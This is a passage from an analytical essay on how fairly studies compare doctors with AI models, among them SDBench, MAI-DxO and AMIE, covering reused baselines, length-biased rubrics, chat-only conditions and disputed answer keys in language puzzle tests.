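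About two-fifths of the benefit was associated with longer answers. Some of the extra length may have been padding, but a physician who knows more useful measures also needs more words to describe them, and adjusting for length removes both effects. A single blinded grader also rated how harmful each response could be. Scores were higher with GPT-4, but ratings of severe harm were almost the same with it (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

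### Newer models against the same doctors

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reported much larger gaps in tests of OpenAI's o1 models, an early generation of reasoning models. The table shows four of the paper's comparisons and where the doctors' answers came from.

| Cases | What earned credit | Doctors | Model | Doctors' answers |
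|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnosis cases | The 19-point form | 74% | 97% | Reused from the 2024 trial |
| Five management cases | The panels' rubrics | 34% | 89% | Reused from the 2025 trial |
| 20 teaching cases | A perfect score for written reasoning | 28 of 80 write-ups | 78 of 80 write-ups | Reused from another study |
| 76 emergency patients on arrival | The right or a very close diagnosis among up to five | 55.3% and 50.0% | 67.1% | New, from two doctors |

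The 34% on management is the median score for the same answers that averaged 35.7% in the earlier trial. The 74% on diagnosis is also the 2024 figure, and no doctors retook either test.

Brodeur and colleagues disclose that they used historical controls, but the reuse is easy to miss. Their abstract mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians, and Raj Manrai, one of the researchers, spoke of "our very large physician baseline" in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). A table published with a comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), lists both Goh trials and the *Science* paper in separate rows, each with a human score. A reader who treats the rows as independent evidence will count the same doctors twice.

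Reusing human scores saves money and keeps the cases identical, but different people may have graded the doctors and the model. According to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), two physicians who had not graded the doctors' management answers scored the model's. They agreed well with each other, but they may still have been stricter or more lenient than the earlier graders. They graded only the model's answers, so they could not have been blind to who wrote them. Mixing in an unlabelled sample of the doctors' old answers would have dealt with both problems.

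The model's lead on the diagnosis form is less certain than it looks from the scores of 97% and 74%. The model answered each of the six cases once, and its estimated lead of 20.2 points had a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. It was also not significantly better than GPT-4.

The management result is much clearer, with a lead of 48.4 points and an interval from 38.3 to 58.5. Length alone probably can't explain it. At 0.3 points per 100 characters, the model would have needed about 16,000 more characters per case than the doctors, or roughly 2,500 words, though that rate comes from doctors' answers and may not hold for much longer ones. Completeness is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a list of twenty sensible measures can earn many points in few words. But GPT-4's median score on the same rubrics was only 42%, so not every model got a large lead from them.

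### What an expert leaves out

The main objection to these forms is that graders can credit only what is on the page. A physician who is sure that a patient has pneumonia may not write that the patient's legs are not swollen, because any colleague would take it for granted. That finding counts slightly against a blood clot in the lung, so she loses points for an incomplete box. A model writes it down because another line takes almost no extra effort. In the notation of the first section, h is negative and m is close to zero, so the model's score improves relative to the doctors' even if it is no better at diagnosis.

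This objection applies more to short human answers than to long model ones. Each box on the 19-point form has a maximum score, so a model gains nothing by writing more than it needs to reach that score. In Everett and colleagues' study, GPT-4 produced five diagnoses and seven next steps per case, and graders counted only the first three of each. Since the model had not been told to rank its next steps, this rule may even have lowered its score.

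Defenders of the form can reply that explaining one's reasoning is part of a doctor's job. Goh and colleagues compare the form to the assessment and plan section of a patient's notes. A colleague who takes over at night needs to know what the first doctor has ruled out and why. The physicians in the trial also had explicit instructions to list findings against each diagnosis, so those who left that box empty had not done part of the task.

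The reply works for judging who writes the more useful record, but it is weaker for judging who diagnoses better, because the points for written findings depend partly on how much a physician bothers to write. Participants received $100 or up to $200 for completing the study, and no patient's care depended on their notes.

In the first trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, though they could have scored around 92% by copying its entries. This fits the objection, because physicians who saw no point in filling every box would have produced the same result. But there are other explanations, and the trial's researchers suggested poor prompting, among other causes. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test why the physicians scored lower.

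### Scores for the diagnosis alone

If the form created the model's lead, the lead should disappear when graders count only diagnoses. The 2024 trial can't show whether it does, because its main article compares final diagnoses only between the two groups of physicians. But the scoring roughly limits how much of the lead final diagnoses could explain. The gap between 74% and 92% is about 3.5 points out of 19, and the final diagnosis is worth 2. Even if GPT-4 had got every final diagnosis right and the physicians none, about 1.5 points of the gap would have come from the other boxes on the form.

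The 20 teaching cases in the *Science* paper offer a better test because graders scored the same answers for both the writing and the diagnoses. On a ten-point scale for how well each answer documented its reasoning, o1-preview got full marks almost three times as often as attendings. Graders also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must consider, each answer listed when the patient first arrived. The model listed a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than attendings or residents. With only 18 usable cases, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but it showed no gap as large as the one in documentation.

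GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern in the study that first collected these human answers. It earned more perfect documentation scores than the doctors did, but Physician's Weekly reports that its diagnostic accuracy was similar to theirs. A high documentation score evidently does not guarantee sound reasoning, since GPT-4 also reasoned incorrectly more often than residents (13.8% of cases against 2.8%) and about as often as attendings (12.5%).

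Everett and colleagues' results, however, indicate that GPT-4 gave physicians some better decisions as well as more complete reasons. In one part of their study, physicians filled in the form, then saw GPT-4's response and could revise their answers. Their total rose by 6.8 percentage points, or about 1.3 of the 19 points. Nearly half of that gain, about 0.6 points, came from the final diagnosis and next steps, which together carry only 4 points and where a fuller list of findings earns nothing.

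The emergency experiment is the strongest evidence that a model can outscore doctors even when its explanations earn no credit. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1 and two internal medicine attendings the records of 76 patients from a Boston hospital. The model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages: arrival, examination by the emergency doctor and admission. A program reduced every answer to a plain list, and two other physicians graded the lists blind. When asked to guess whether a person or a model had written a list, the graders mostly said they could not tell.

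The model gave the right diagnosis, or a very close one, for 67.1% of patients on arrival, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two attending doctors. By admission, the figures were 81.6% for the model and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors, and the model's lead over the better doctor had shrunk from nine patients to two. The records at the later stages included the treating doctors' own assessments, which the model and both attendings could read.

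Two doctors are a very small baseline, and writing more than 200 lists each may have tired them. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), also objected to the press release's reference to emergency room decisions, because the task was to give a second opinion from the records, "not real-time decision-making or patient management".

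Scoring a list of diagnoses still rewards completeness to some extent. A doctor who writes down two diagnoses has two chances of including the right one, while a model that always gives five has five chances. Capping the list at five limits this advantage, but to remove it, the test would have to require the same number of diagnoses from everyone or score only the first choice.

Other studies that separate the first choice from the list give mixed results:

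- *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* (2026) compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 real cases. All five models gave more comprehensive lists. Three were also significantly better on the main diagnosis, with 86% to 90% against 77.5%.
- *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) scored hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek's model was nearly perfect at listing alternative diagnoses and the evidence that separates them, but physicians were significantly better on the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to put the right answer among the alternatives instead of first.
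- Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases and found the opposite weakness. The models did worst on lists of possible diagnoses and better on the final one.

Rao and colleagues' result shows that models do not earn easy points on every list, since much depends on how graders score the list. Across these studies, the model's lead is usually largest where graders reward full written reasoning, and it shrinks, and sometimes disappears, where only the diagnosis counts. The studies also differ in their cases, doctors and models, so we can't measure the form's effect by subtracting the gap in diagnosis scores in one study from the gap in form scores in another.

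### Rubrics with a correction for length

Tests of medical chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. HealthBench, from 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the rubrics for grading the chatbot's next reply. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. HealthBench Professional, from 2026, has 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, and physicians wrote a rubric for each task.

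A physician might answer such a question in three sentences with the most important advice, while a model might write a page that also covers warning signs, side effects and when to seek help. If the rubric has a point for each of these, the model's answer scores higher, whether or not the person asking needed all of it.

HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that combines several medical benchmarks, the adjustment applies to each reply before averaging, and only the final average has to lie between 0 and 100. *InclusionMed* ran each model eight times on every task, which gives 4,200 graded replies per model.

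An invented example shows what such a correction can do to a comparison with doctors. A physician's reply of 500 characters earns 40 points, and a model's reply of 2,500 characters earns 55. At the management trial's rate of 0.3 points per 100 characters, the extra length accounts for 6 points, so the model's lead falls from 15 points to 9. (HealthBench Professional has its own formula, and the right rate would differ from test to test.)

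The correction for length is crude. It penalises a long reply even when the patient needs all of it, and a physician who left out something obvious still loses the point. It also treats a reply that is long because it is repetitive the same as one that is long because it covers more of the rubric.

A more direct approach is to change what earns credit. *InclusionMed* includes a private set of 312 diagnostic cases in which an answer counts only if the main diagnosis is correct and the answer makes no unsupported diagnostic claims. Listing more findings therefore cannot make up for a wrong diagnosis, and each additional claim could make the answer fail.

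## Doctors tested through chat interfaces

In most written cases described so far, doctors could read the patient's history and test results before they answered. In a clinic, a doctor starts with a complaint and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Several studies compare doctors and models at this by having both question a simulated patient. Since language models work in text, the doctors usually have to type into a chat window what they would normally say aloud.

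### A case file that answers questions

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) produced one of the largest gaps of this kind. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The journal publishes these cases for teaching and chooses them partly because they are difficult.

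Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, whom antibiotics had not helped. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. Three programs respond:

- **The gatekeeper** is a language model that holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. It refuses vague requests, so a doctor has to order a named test and can't just ask for "blood work". If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. In early trials it had answered "not available", which told people that they were on the wrong track.
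- **The judge** is another language model, which compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.
- **The cost estimator** adds up the prices of the tests and charges $300 for each visit. A visit is a run of questions that ends when the doctor or model orders a test.

Physicians who checked the gatekeeper and the judge found too few errors to explain a gap of more than 60 points. They flagged eight of 508 gatekeeper answers as potentially problematic and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 final diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from doctors, and disagreed with the judge on five.

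The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used a chat window connected to the same gatekeeper as the models and had no limit on time or tests. On average, each doctor completed 36 of the 56 most recent cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each, or about seven hours per doctor. Together they gave 764 diagnoses.

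| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a simulated panel of doctors | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several such panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best doctor got 41% right. Microsoft calls its scaffold for the simulated panels the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. The company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described MAI-DxO's success rate as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

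The models' scores cover all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only 56. This mismatch probably makes the gap look slightly smaller than it was, because the models tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

### Diagnosis without references

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They explained that the original cases are online, so a doctor could have searched for the symptoms and found the published answer, and that some search engines show AI-written summaries, which might have given hints. Banning language models also served the purpose of the study, which was to measure the doctors' own ability.

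These are good reasons, but the ban affects doctors and models differently. The models had no search tool either, but they had been trained on a great deal of medical text and could draw on it without looking anything up. A generalist who suspects a rare disease would normally read about it before ordering a biopsy. Nori et al. acknowledge that doctors in practice can consult search engines, textbooks and colleagues.

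*Science* published a new version of the study in October 2026, and this time some doctors had references. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the accuracy as 22% for general practitioners without references, 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches, and 83% for MAI-DxO. The effect of references on the gap is then:

gap without references = 83 − 22 = 61 points

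gap with references = 83 − 36 = 47 points

Allowing the doctors to use references closed 14 points of the 61-point gap, or 23%. In the notation of the first section, the ban on references gave the doctors an h of about −14.

That estimate assumes that the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike, which the news coverage does not establish. 박 mentions no random assignment and does not say whether the groups had similar experience or spent similar time on each case. The true effect of references could be smaller than 14 points if the doctors who had them were also more experienced, or larger if the doctors without them were the stronger group. Internet access also brings back the original worry that someone might find the published case, which would inflate the 36%. Even if the effect of references were twice as large, the AI would still lead by 33 points.

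The choice of baseline had a large effect on headlines about the same study. 박 reported that the AI was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which is roughly 83 divided by 22. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) described the AI as "more than twice as accurate", which fits 83 divided by 36.

Giving references only to the doctors also makes the comparison unequal, since a model might do better with them too. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google researchers (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested primary care doctors and Google's medical system AMIE on 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, both with and without access to drug information.

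| Questions | Doctors, without → with references | AMIE, without → with references | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282 easier ones | 46.6% → 67.4% | 52.8% → 73.8% | 6.2 → 6.4 points |
| 318 harder ones | 41.5% → 47.8% | 50.6% → 57.9% | 9.1 → 10.1 points |

References raised everyone's scores but hardly changed the lead. The doctors had a slight advantage because the researchers gave them the relevant drug label for each question, while AMIE had to find it. Banning references would therefore have caused little bias in this test, although it would have made both sides score much lower. The same may not hold for SDBench, where the difficulty is often thinking of a rare disease, which is a much broader question than one a drug label answers.

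### Typing one request at a time

In the main results, models could also send the gatekeeper several requests in one turn, and MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests. Doctors could send only one request at a time, because Nori and colleagues wanted the chat window to be easier to use. When they limited MAI-DxO to single requests on the 56 test cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its costs fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

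This check shows that sending requests in batches did not help the model, but it does not measure how making single requests affected the doctors, who had to type each one. In a published transcript about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, MAI-DxO asked 15 questions in three turns before ordering any test. Many had several parts, such as a request for every medicine and supplement she took, with doses and starting dates. The questions total nearly 400 words. A doctor typing 40 words a minute would need almost ten minutes to enter them, and the doctors spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each case.

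Doctors asked an average of 6.6 questions per case. They could shorten many of MAI-DxO's questions to a few words ("current meds?"), and an experienced doctor may not need them all. But doctors had to type every question and were told to complete as many of the 36 cases as possible, so they had a reason to stop asking early even without a time limit.

Learning how the gatekeeper responds also helps. In its third turn on the same case, MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had had any scans in the past few months. The gatekeeper replied with the findings of two CT scans and an MRI. The $300 price of a visit covered the question, whereas ordering the scans would have added their full cost. Microsoft's team had 248 other cases for developing MAI-DxO and could notice such things. Nori and colleagues mention no practice cases for the doctors, who did not learn which of their diagnoses were right.

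Nobody has measured how much the doctors would have gained from speaking to a person or from practising with the gatekeeper. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two other studies that help to put the 19.9% in context. McDuff and colleagues (2025) used 302 cases from the same journal series but gave doctors the written case and let them list ten diagnoses. Twenty internists working without the AI included the right diagnosis 44.4% of the time, and a Google model did so 59.1% of the time. Full information and ten guesses should raise the score, so the difference from 19.9% does not measure the chat window's effect.

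Ferber and colleagues (2026) kept the interactive format but used emergency cases with only eight possible diagnoses. Ten doctors got 78.1% right, and the AI got 87.8%. Doctors can evidently score well when they have to request information from a simulated hospital record, so the low scores on SDBench are probably due more to the difficulty of the cases than to the format, though both could contribute.

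### One doctor against a simulated panel

Each human doctor worked alone, whereas MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors who debate before each move. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The most accurate version runs several panels independently and uses another panel to choose the final diagnosis.

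One case shows how the debate can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With a simple prompt, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered an expensive brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons the patient might have found in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

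The simulated panel accounts for little of the gap between o3 and the doctors. With a simple prompt and no panel, o3 scored 78.6%, 58.7 points above the doctors. Adding the panel raised its score by 3.3 points, and combining several panels added another 3.6. The panel helped weaker models considerably more, and the average gain across all the models tested was 11 points. In the 2026 results, too, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

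These figures measure how much a panel helps a model. A panel might help doctors far more, because real doctors know different things, while the five simulated ones all rely on the same model. The 2025 data would allow a rough test of this, because the 764 human diagnoses come to nearly 14 per case. The researchers could have pooled the diagnoses for each case and scored the group's answer, much as the strongest version of MAI-DxO pools the answers of several panels.

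A simple calculation gives an upper estimate of what pooling could achieve. If each of 14 doctors had an independent 20% chance of getting a case right, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96

The real figure would be lower, because some cases are too hard for nearly everyone and others are easy for most. The group would also have to recognise the right answer among a dozen wrong ones. But the calculation shows that a team can do well even when its members have a low average score individually.

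The choice of doctors matters as well as their number. All 21 were generalists, and many of these cases would normally go to specialists. Nori and colleagues give the example of a complicated cancer, where a primary care doctor forms a first impression and refers the patient to an oncologist, who oversees the advanced tests. On SDBench, the generalist has to do the specialist's part too. 박 and Сизов both repeat TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams usually handle such cases and were not included in the comparison.

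Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether researchers should compare AI systems with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". They think it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and suggest that the AI did well because it combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth.

The right baseline depends on what the AI would replace. A rural clinic with one doctor and no specialist nearby can reasonably compare the AI with that doctor, and Nori and colleagues mention such clinics as a place where it could help. A large teaching hospital would need to compare the AI with its own referral system, which SDBench did not do. There is good evidence that AI outperforms a generalist working alone on very hard cases, but showing that it outperforms medicine as a whole would require a different baseline.

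The gap was smaller on more typical cases. In the 2026 study, according to 박, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of cases from American emergency admissions, while doctors correctly diagnosed 47%. Its lead was 33 percentage points, compared with 47 points on the journal's cases when doctors had references. Nori, Daswani and colleagues' website *SDBench* includes cases drawn from hospital records, which other researchers can use to repeat the comparison on more ordinary patients.

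The journal's cases also include no patients who are healthy or have only trivial complaints, so always suspecting a rare disease does not reduce accuracy. Primary care doctors learn to suspect common causes first, since most patients with a headache do not have a brain tumour. This habit serves patients well in a clinic but can lower a doctor's score on SDBench. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

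### Patient actors and text chat

Google's studies of AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, replace the gatekeeper with a person. They adapt the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which medical students interview an actor playing a patient and examiners score the students against a fixed list of criteria. In the first three studies below, both the doctors and AMIE interviewed the actors by live text chat.

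| Study | Doctors | What counted | Doctors' score | AMIE's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues (2025), 159 scenarios | 20 in primary care | Right diagnosis ranked first | 66% | 78% |
| The same study | The same 20 | Right diagnosis in the top three | 76% | 90% |
| Saab and colleagues (2026), with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents | 19 in primary care | Right diagnosis in the top three | 68% | 80% |
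| Liévin and colleagues (2026), 100 scenarios over three visits | 21 in primary care | Appropriate overall plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes the text chat in the Tu and Liévin studies as unfamiliar to the doctors. Doctors in the Liévin study also could not review a patient's chart, which they would do in normal care. The paper notes that the Saab study lacked non-verbal cues, physical examination and the usual contact between doctor and patient.

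Text chat can lower a doctor's scores for both diagnosis and warmth. In person, a doctor can hear that a patient is short of breath and see them wince when they bend down. In a chat, the patient has to notice these things and describe them. The doctor also has to type reassurance that a nod or tone of voice would normally convey. AMIE can't see or hear the patient either, but text is its normal medium.

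The main advantage of chat is that it hides who is answering. The Tu study was double-blind and the Liévin study was blinded, which would have been impossible if the patient actors had met the doctors in person. Using chat therefore made the ratings fairer but put the doctors at a disadvantage. Whether it made the comparison less biased overall depends on which bias is larger, and the size of both is unknown.

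The Liévin study matched several other conditions. The same scenarios went to a doctor and to AMIE in random order, both could consult the same clinical guidelines, and three independent specialists rated each plan. AMIE led in overall appropriateness by 23 points at the first visit, 16 at the second and 17 at the third.

AMIE's lead was especially large for precise treatment recommendations, which name the drug, its dose and how long to take it. At the first visit, AMIE scored 96% on these and the doctors 62%. Both wrote their plans in a questionnaire after each visit, so, as with written reasoning forms, a doctor who knew the dose but did not type it could lose credit. For avoiding inappropriate investigations, Liévin and colleagues report similar scores at the third visit, 88% for AMIE and 90% for the doctors. The two were also about even in choosing the right guidelines.

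But the doctors' shorter answers probably do not explain all of AMIE's lead. Specialists judged AMIE's treatments appropriate in 87% of first visits and the doctors' in 66%. A brief plan may look less appropriate than a detailed one, so this measure may partly reflect precision. Still, at the second visit, AMIE avoided inappropriate treatments in 99% of cases and the doctors in 91%, and a plan is unlikely to fail that measure because it leaves out the dose.

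*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested clinicians under rules made for an AI system. A version of AMIE worked by text under guardrails that restricted how it could conduct the consultation. A group of primary care doctors with less than five years' experience and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to work by text under the same guardrails. The study can show who works better within that system, but it is weaker evidence of who is the better clinician, because the people had to learn a new way of consulting, while the developers had built the AI around the restrictions.

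### Doctors who can speak to the patient

A later study let the doctors talk. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, built a version of AMIE that speaks, listens and watches the patient through a camera. For example, it can ask a patient to hold out both arms and then look for one drifting downwards. Ten primary care doctors and AMIE each consulted patient actors by video in 100 scenarios, and AMIE also held consultations by text.

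A panel of 20 other doctors rated the video version of AMIE as at least as good as the doctors at taking a history, diagnosing and managing the condition, and observing and examining the patient. The actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their condition, but preferred the doctors for rapport and for making them feel like partners in their care. AMIE still had trouble with fine anatomical detail, subtle emotion and very rapid movements.

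Doctors in the study could speak to and see the patient, but they still did not outperform the AI on the clinical measures. This makes it hard to argue that typing alone had put doctors behind. The study also used a mix of cases, including some patients whose complaints had already resolved, whereas SDBench's cases were all difficult.

However, Nagda and colleagues asked the doctors to keep their cameras off, because AMIE had no face and they wanted to avoid bias from a person's appearance. The actors could hear the doctors but couldn't make eye contact or see their facial expressions. That probably made rapport harder to build, yet the doctors still did better than AMIE on it. The ten doctors also averaged only 4.5 years' experience after residency, and doctors with two or three times as much would have made a stronger baseline.

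Conditions also differed in the written part of the test. After the consultation, AMIE and the doctors filled in a questionnaire with their diagnoses, observations and recommendations. AMIE used extra computation to write several drafts and combine them. Without knowing how long the doctors had and how much care they took, it is hard to tell whether this process matched or exceeded their opportunity to revise.

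The pilot had the most useful design for measuring the effect of chat. Nagda and colleagues tested both AMIE and doctors in text, audio and video, with 20 scenarios in each of the six combinations. Comparing the doctors' text and video scores would estimate how much typing handicapped them, and the same comparison for AMIE would show whether text helped or hurt the model. But with 20 consultations per combination, one consultation changes a percentage score by 5 points, so only a large effect would stand out. The main study kept AMIE's text version but had no doctors consulting by text, so it could show that actors preferred AMIE by video to AMIE by text, but not how much better the doctors did when they could talk.

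Google has also tried AMIE with real patients, whose doctors consulted in their usual way. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment, and the doctor could read the transcript or a summary beforehand. In 44 surveys from doctors who had that chance, they rated the preparation as helpful in 75% and said in 57% that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The surveys measured how useful AMIE was to doctors, so they do not provide a new human baseline.

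## Sentence and picture tests given under different rules

In the medical studies, most of the questionable conditions lowered the doctors' scores. Conditions can also lower a model's score, and researchers sometimes disagree about which conditions are equal. *Matched elicitation* means giving people and models conditions that are equivalent by a stated standard. On a set of 40 short puzzles, people beat GPT-4 under one such standard but lose to it under another.

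### Forty puzzle sentences

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, set out to write questions that anyone who understands English could answer. The questions used common verbs and proper names, and contained no negation. Seven models answered each question six times, three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. 400 native English speakers, recruited online, each answered 20 of the questions three times.

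People got about 90% right. The models as a group did no better than chance, and the best of them, GPT-4, averaged 83%. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand language in a way that matches people. (The final version of the paper appeared in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones in it.)

One puzzle consists of the statements "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary" and "Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary", followed by the question of whether, in this context, Mary was kissed. The reader has to work out from the passive clauses that Mary kissed both Alice and Cleo. Neither statement mentions anyone kissing Mary, so the expected answer is "no". The reader must also ignore the fact that people often return a kiss.

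In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had done so well because they could look back at the statement after reading the question. They gave the same puzzles to 120 new people. The half who saw the statement and the question on one page got 85.2% right, while the half who could not go back to the statement once they saw the question got 73.0%.

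The published version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), added a December 2025 test of GPT-5. The table shows each model's lead over people, in percentage points, under each condition.

| People tested | People's score | Falcon (76%) | GPT-4 (81%) | o1-mini and GPT-5 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 90% | −14 | −9 | +10 |
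| New study, rereading allowed | 85.2% | −9.2 | −4.2 | +14.8 |
| New study, no rereading | 73.0% | +3 | +8 | +27 |

The scores for Falcon and GPT-4 are for the one-word answers from the original study. The test has 40 puzzles, so GPT-4's 4.2-point deficit is fewer than two puzzles and its 8-point lead is about three. It is therefore uncertain in both cases whether GPT-4 does better or worse than people. The 12-point drop in people's scores is much more certain. OpenAI's newer reasoning models made no mistakes, so they beat the average person on this test whether or not people can reread. They only tie with the best people, because 51 of the original 400 also had perfect scores.

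### Which reading condition is the fairer match

Rakshit and colleagues think the version without rereading is the better test of ordinary comprehension, because listeners hear a sentence once and readers mostly go back only when they have failed to understand. In their view, someone who scans a statement for the answer to a known question is solving a puzzle. They also point out that some models' word predictions track human reading times in experiments where people see the words one after another.

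But a model can attend to every earlier word, including the statement, while it answers the question, as Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge. The link with reading times suggests that similar words are unexpected for models and people, but it doesn't mean that models have human-like memory. The condition with rereading therefore seems the closer match, and people scored slightly higher than GPT-4 in it.

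Neither letting people reread the statement nor preventing it exactly matches a chat model's conditions. Chat models usually process text from left to right, so they take in the statement before they know the question. That is a little like reading the statement once and taking perfect notes. People who can reread have a small advantage because they can search the text with the question in mind, while those who can't must rely on memory. A reasoning model can go over the statement again in its written steps.

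Whether forgetting is an unfair handicap depends on the purpose of the test. Someone following a conversation has to remember what was said, so a test of that skill should include the memory load. Someone checking a contract can reread the clause, so a test of that skill should allow rereading. A claim that GPT-4 understood the sentences better than people did depends on counting memory as part of the skill, while Dentella and colleagues' claim that people did better depends on leaving it out.

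It is also unclear why people scored 90% in the original study and 85.2% in the new one, when both groups could reread. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that the original score included two very easy attention checks, which made up 5% of the trials. The preprint by Dentella and colleagues states that the analysis left them out. Even if it included them, perfect answers on 5% of trials would have raised a score of 85.2% only to

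0.95 × 85.2 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 85.9%

so most of the difference must have another cause. Practice is one candidate, because people in the original study saw every question three times and people in the new one saw it once.

### Long answers and disputed answer keys

The original study also compared people with models that could answer at any length. Every person gave one-word answers, even those who were free to write more, while the models usually added explanations. Dentella and colleagues accepted a long answer if it contained no clear error, so in practice only the models could lose points for a bad explanation.

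On the puzzle about Mary, for example, the model Llama 2 answered "No", as expected, but explained that Mary had received the kisses. The original coders marked the answer wrong, which Goldberg and colleagues list as a coding error. The explanation does get the roles backwards, but a person who typed "no" for an equally confused reason would have earned the point. In one of the clearer cases, the coders marked Falcon wrong for saying that Andrew was laughed at by Molly, which was both true and the expected answer.

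Rakshit and colleagues then asked 350 people to judge all 840 of the models' long answers. The researchers overturned the original mark when at least 80% of an answer's judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, raising the models' combined score by 137 answers, or about 16 percentage points.

The gain could easily be smaller or larger than that, because the judges did not reach 80% agreement either way on about 38% of the answers. The judges were also ordinary readers, who find these puzzles hard. A fluent explanation may have persuaded some of them to accept a wrong answer. The new marks do not affect the table above, which uses only one-word answers.

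A larger problem is that the answer key counts some answers based on ordinary knowledge as errors. Sixteen of the 40 puzzles ask about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other, so a reader may assume that somebody kissed Mary back. People in the original study and in both new groups made more mistakes on these puzzles, and so did Google's Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. This shared pattern also weakens the claim that the models' mistakes were distinctly non-human.

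Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people answer sample questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. When they had to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

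Dentella and colleagues had also opened their paper with examples of sentences whose grammar GPT-3 and ChatGPT had misjudged, without reporting any human judgments. When Goldberg and colleagues asked people to rate seven of these sentences from 1 to 7, "The key to the drawers are on the table" got 4.71, although it breaks a rule of agreement. People's average ratings fell on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the official answer for five of the seven sentences. (The researchers count six, because they used a slightly lower cut-off.)

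A model's instructions can determine which standard it follows. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o gave ratings similar to people's on new sentences of the same kinds. When Rakshit and colleagues told it to answer as a linguist who judges only whether the rules of English can generate a sentence, it matched the official answers on five of seven. If testers want those answers but do not say so, they are partly measuring whether the model guesses their theory of grammar.

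### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

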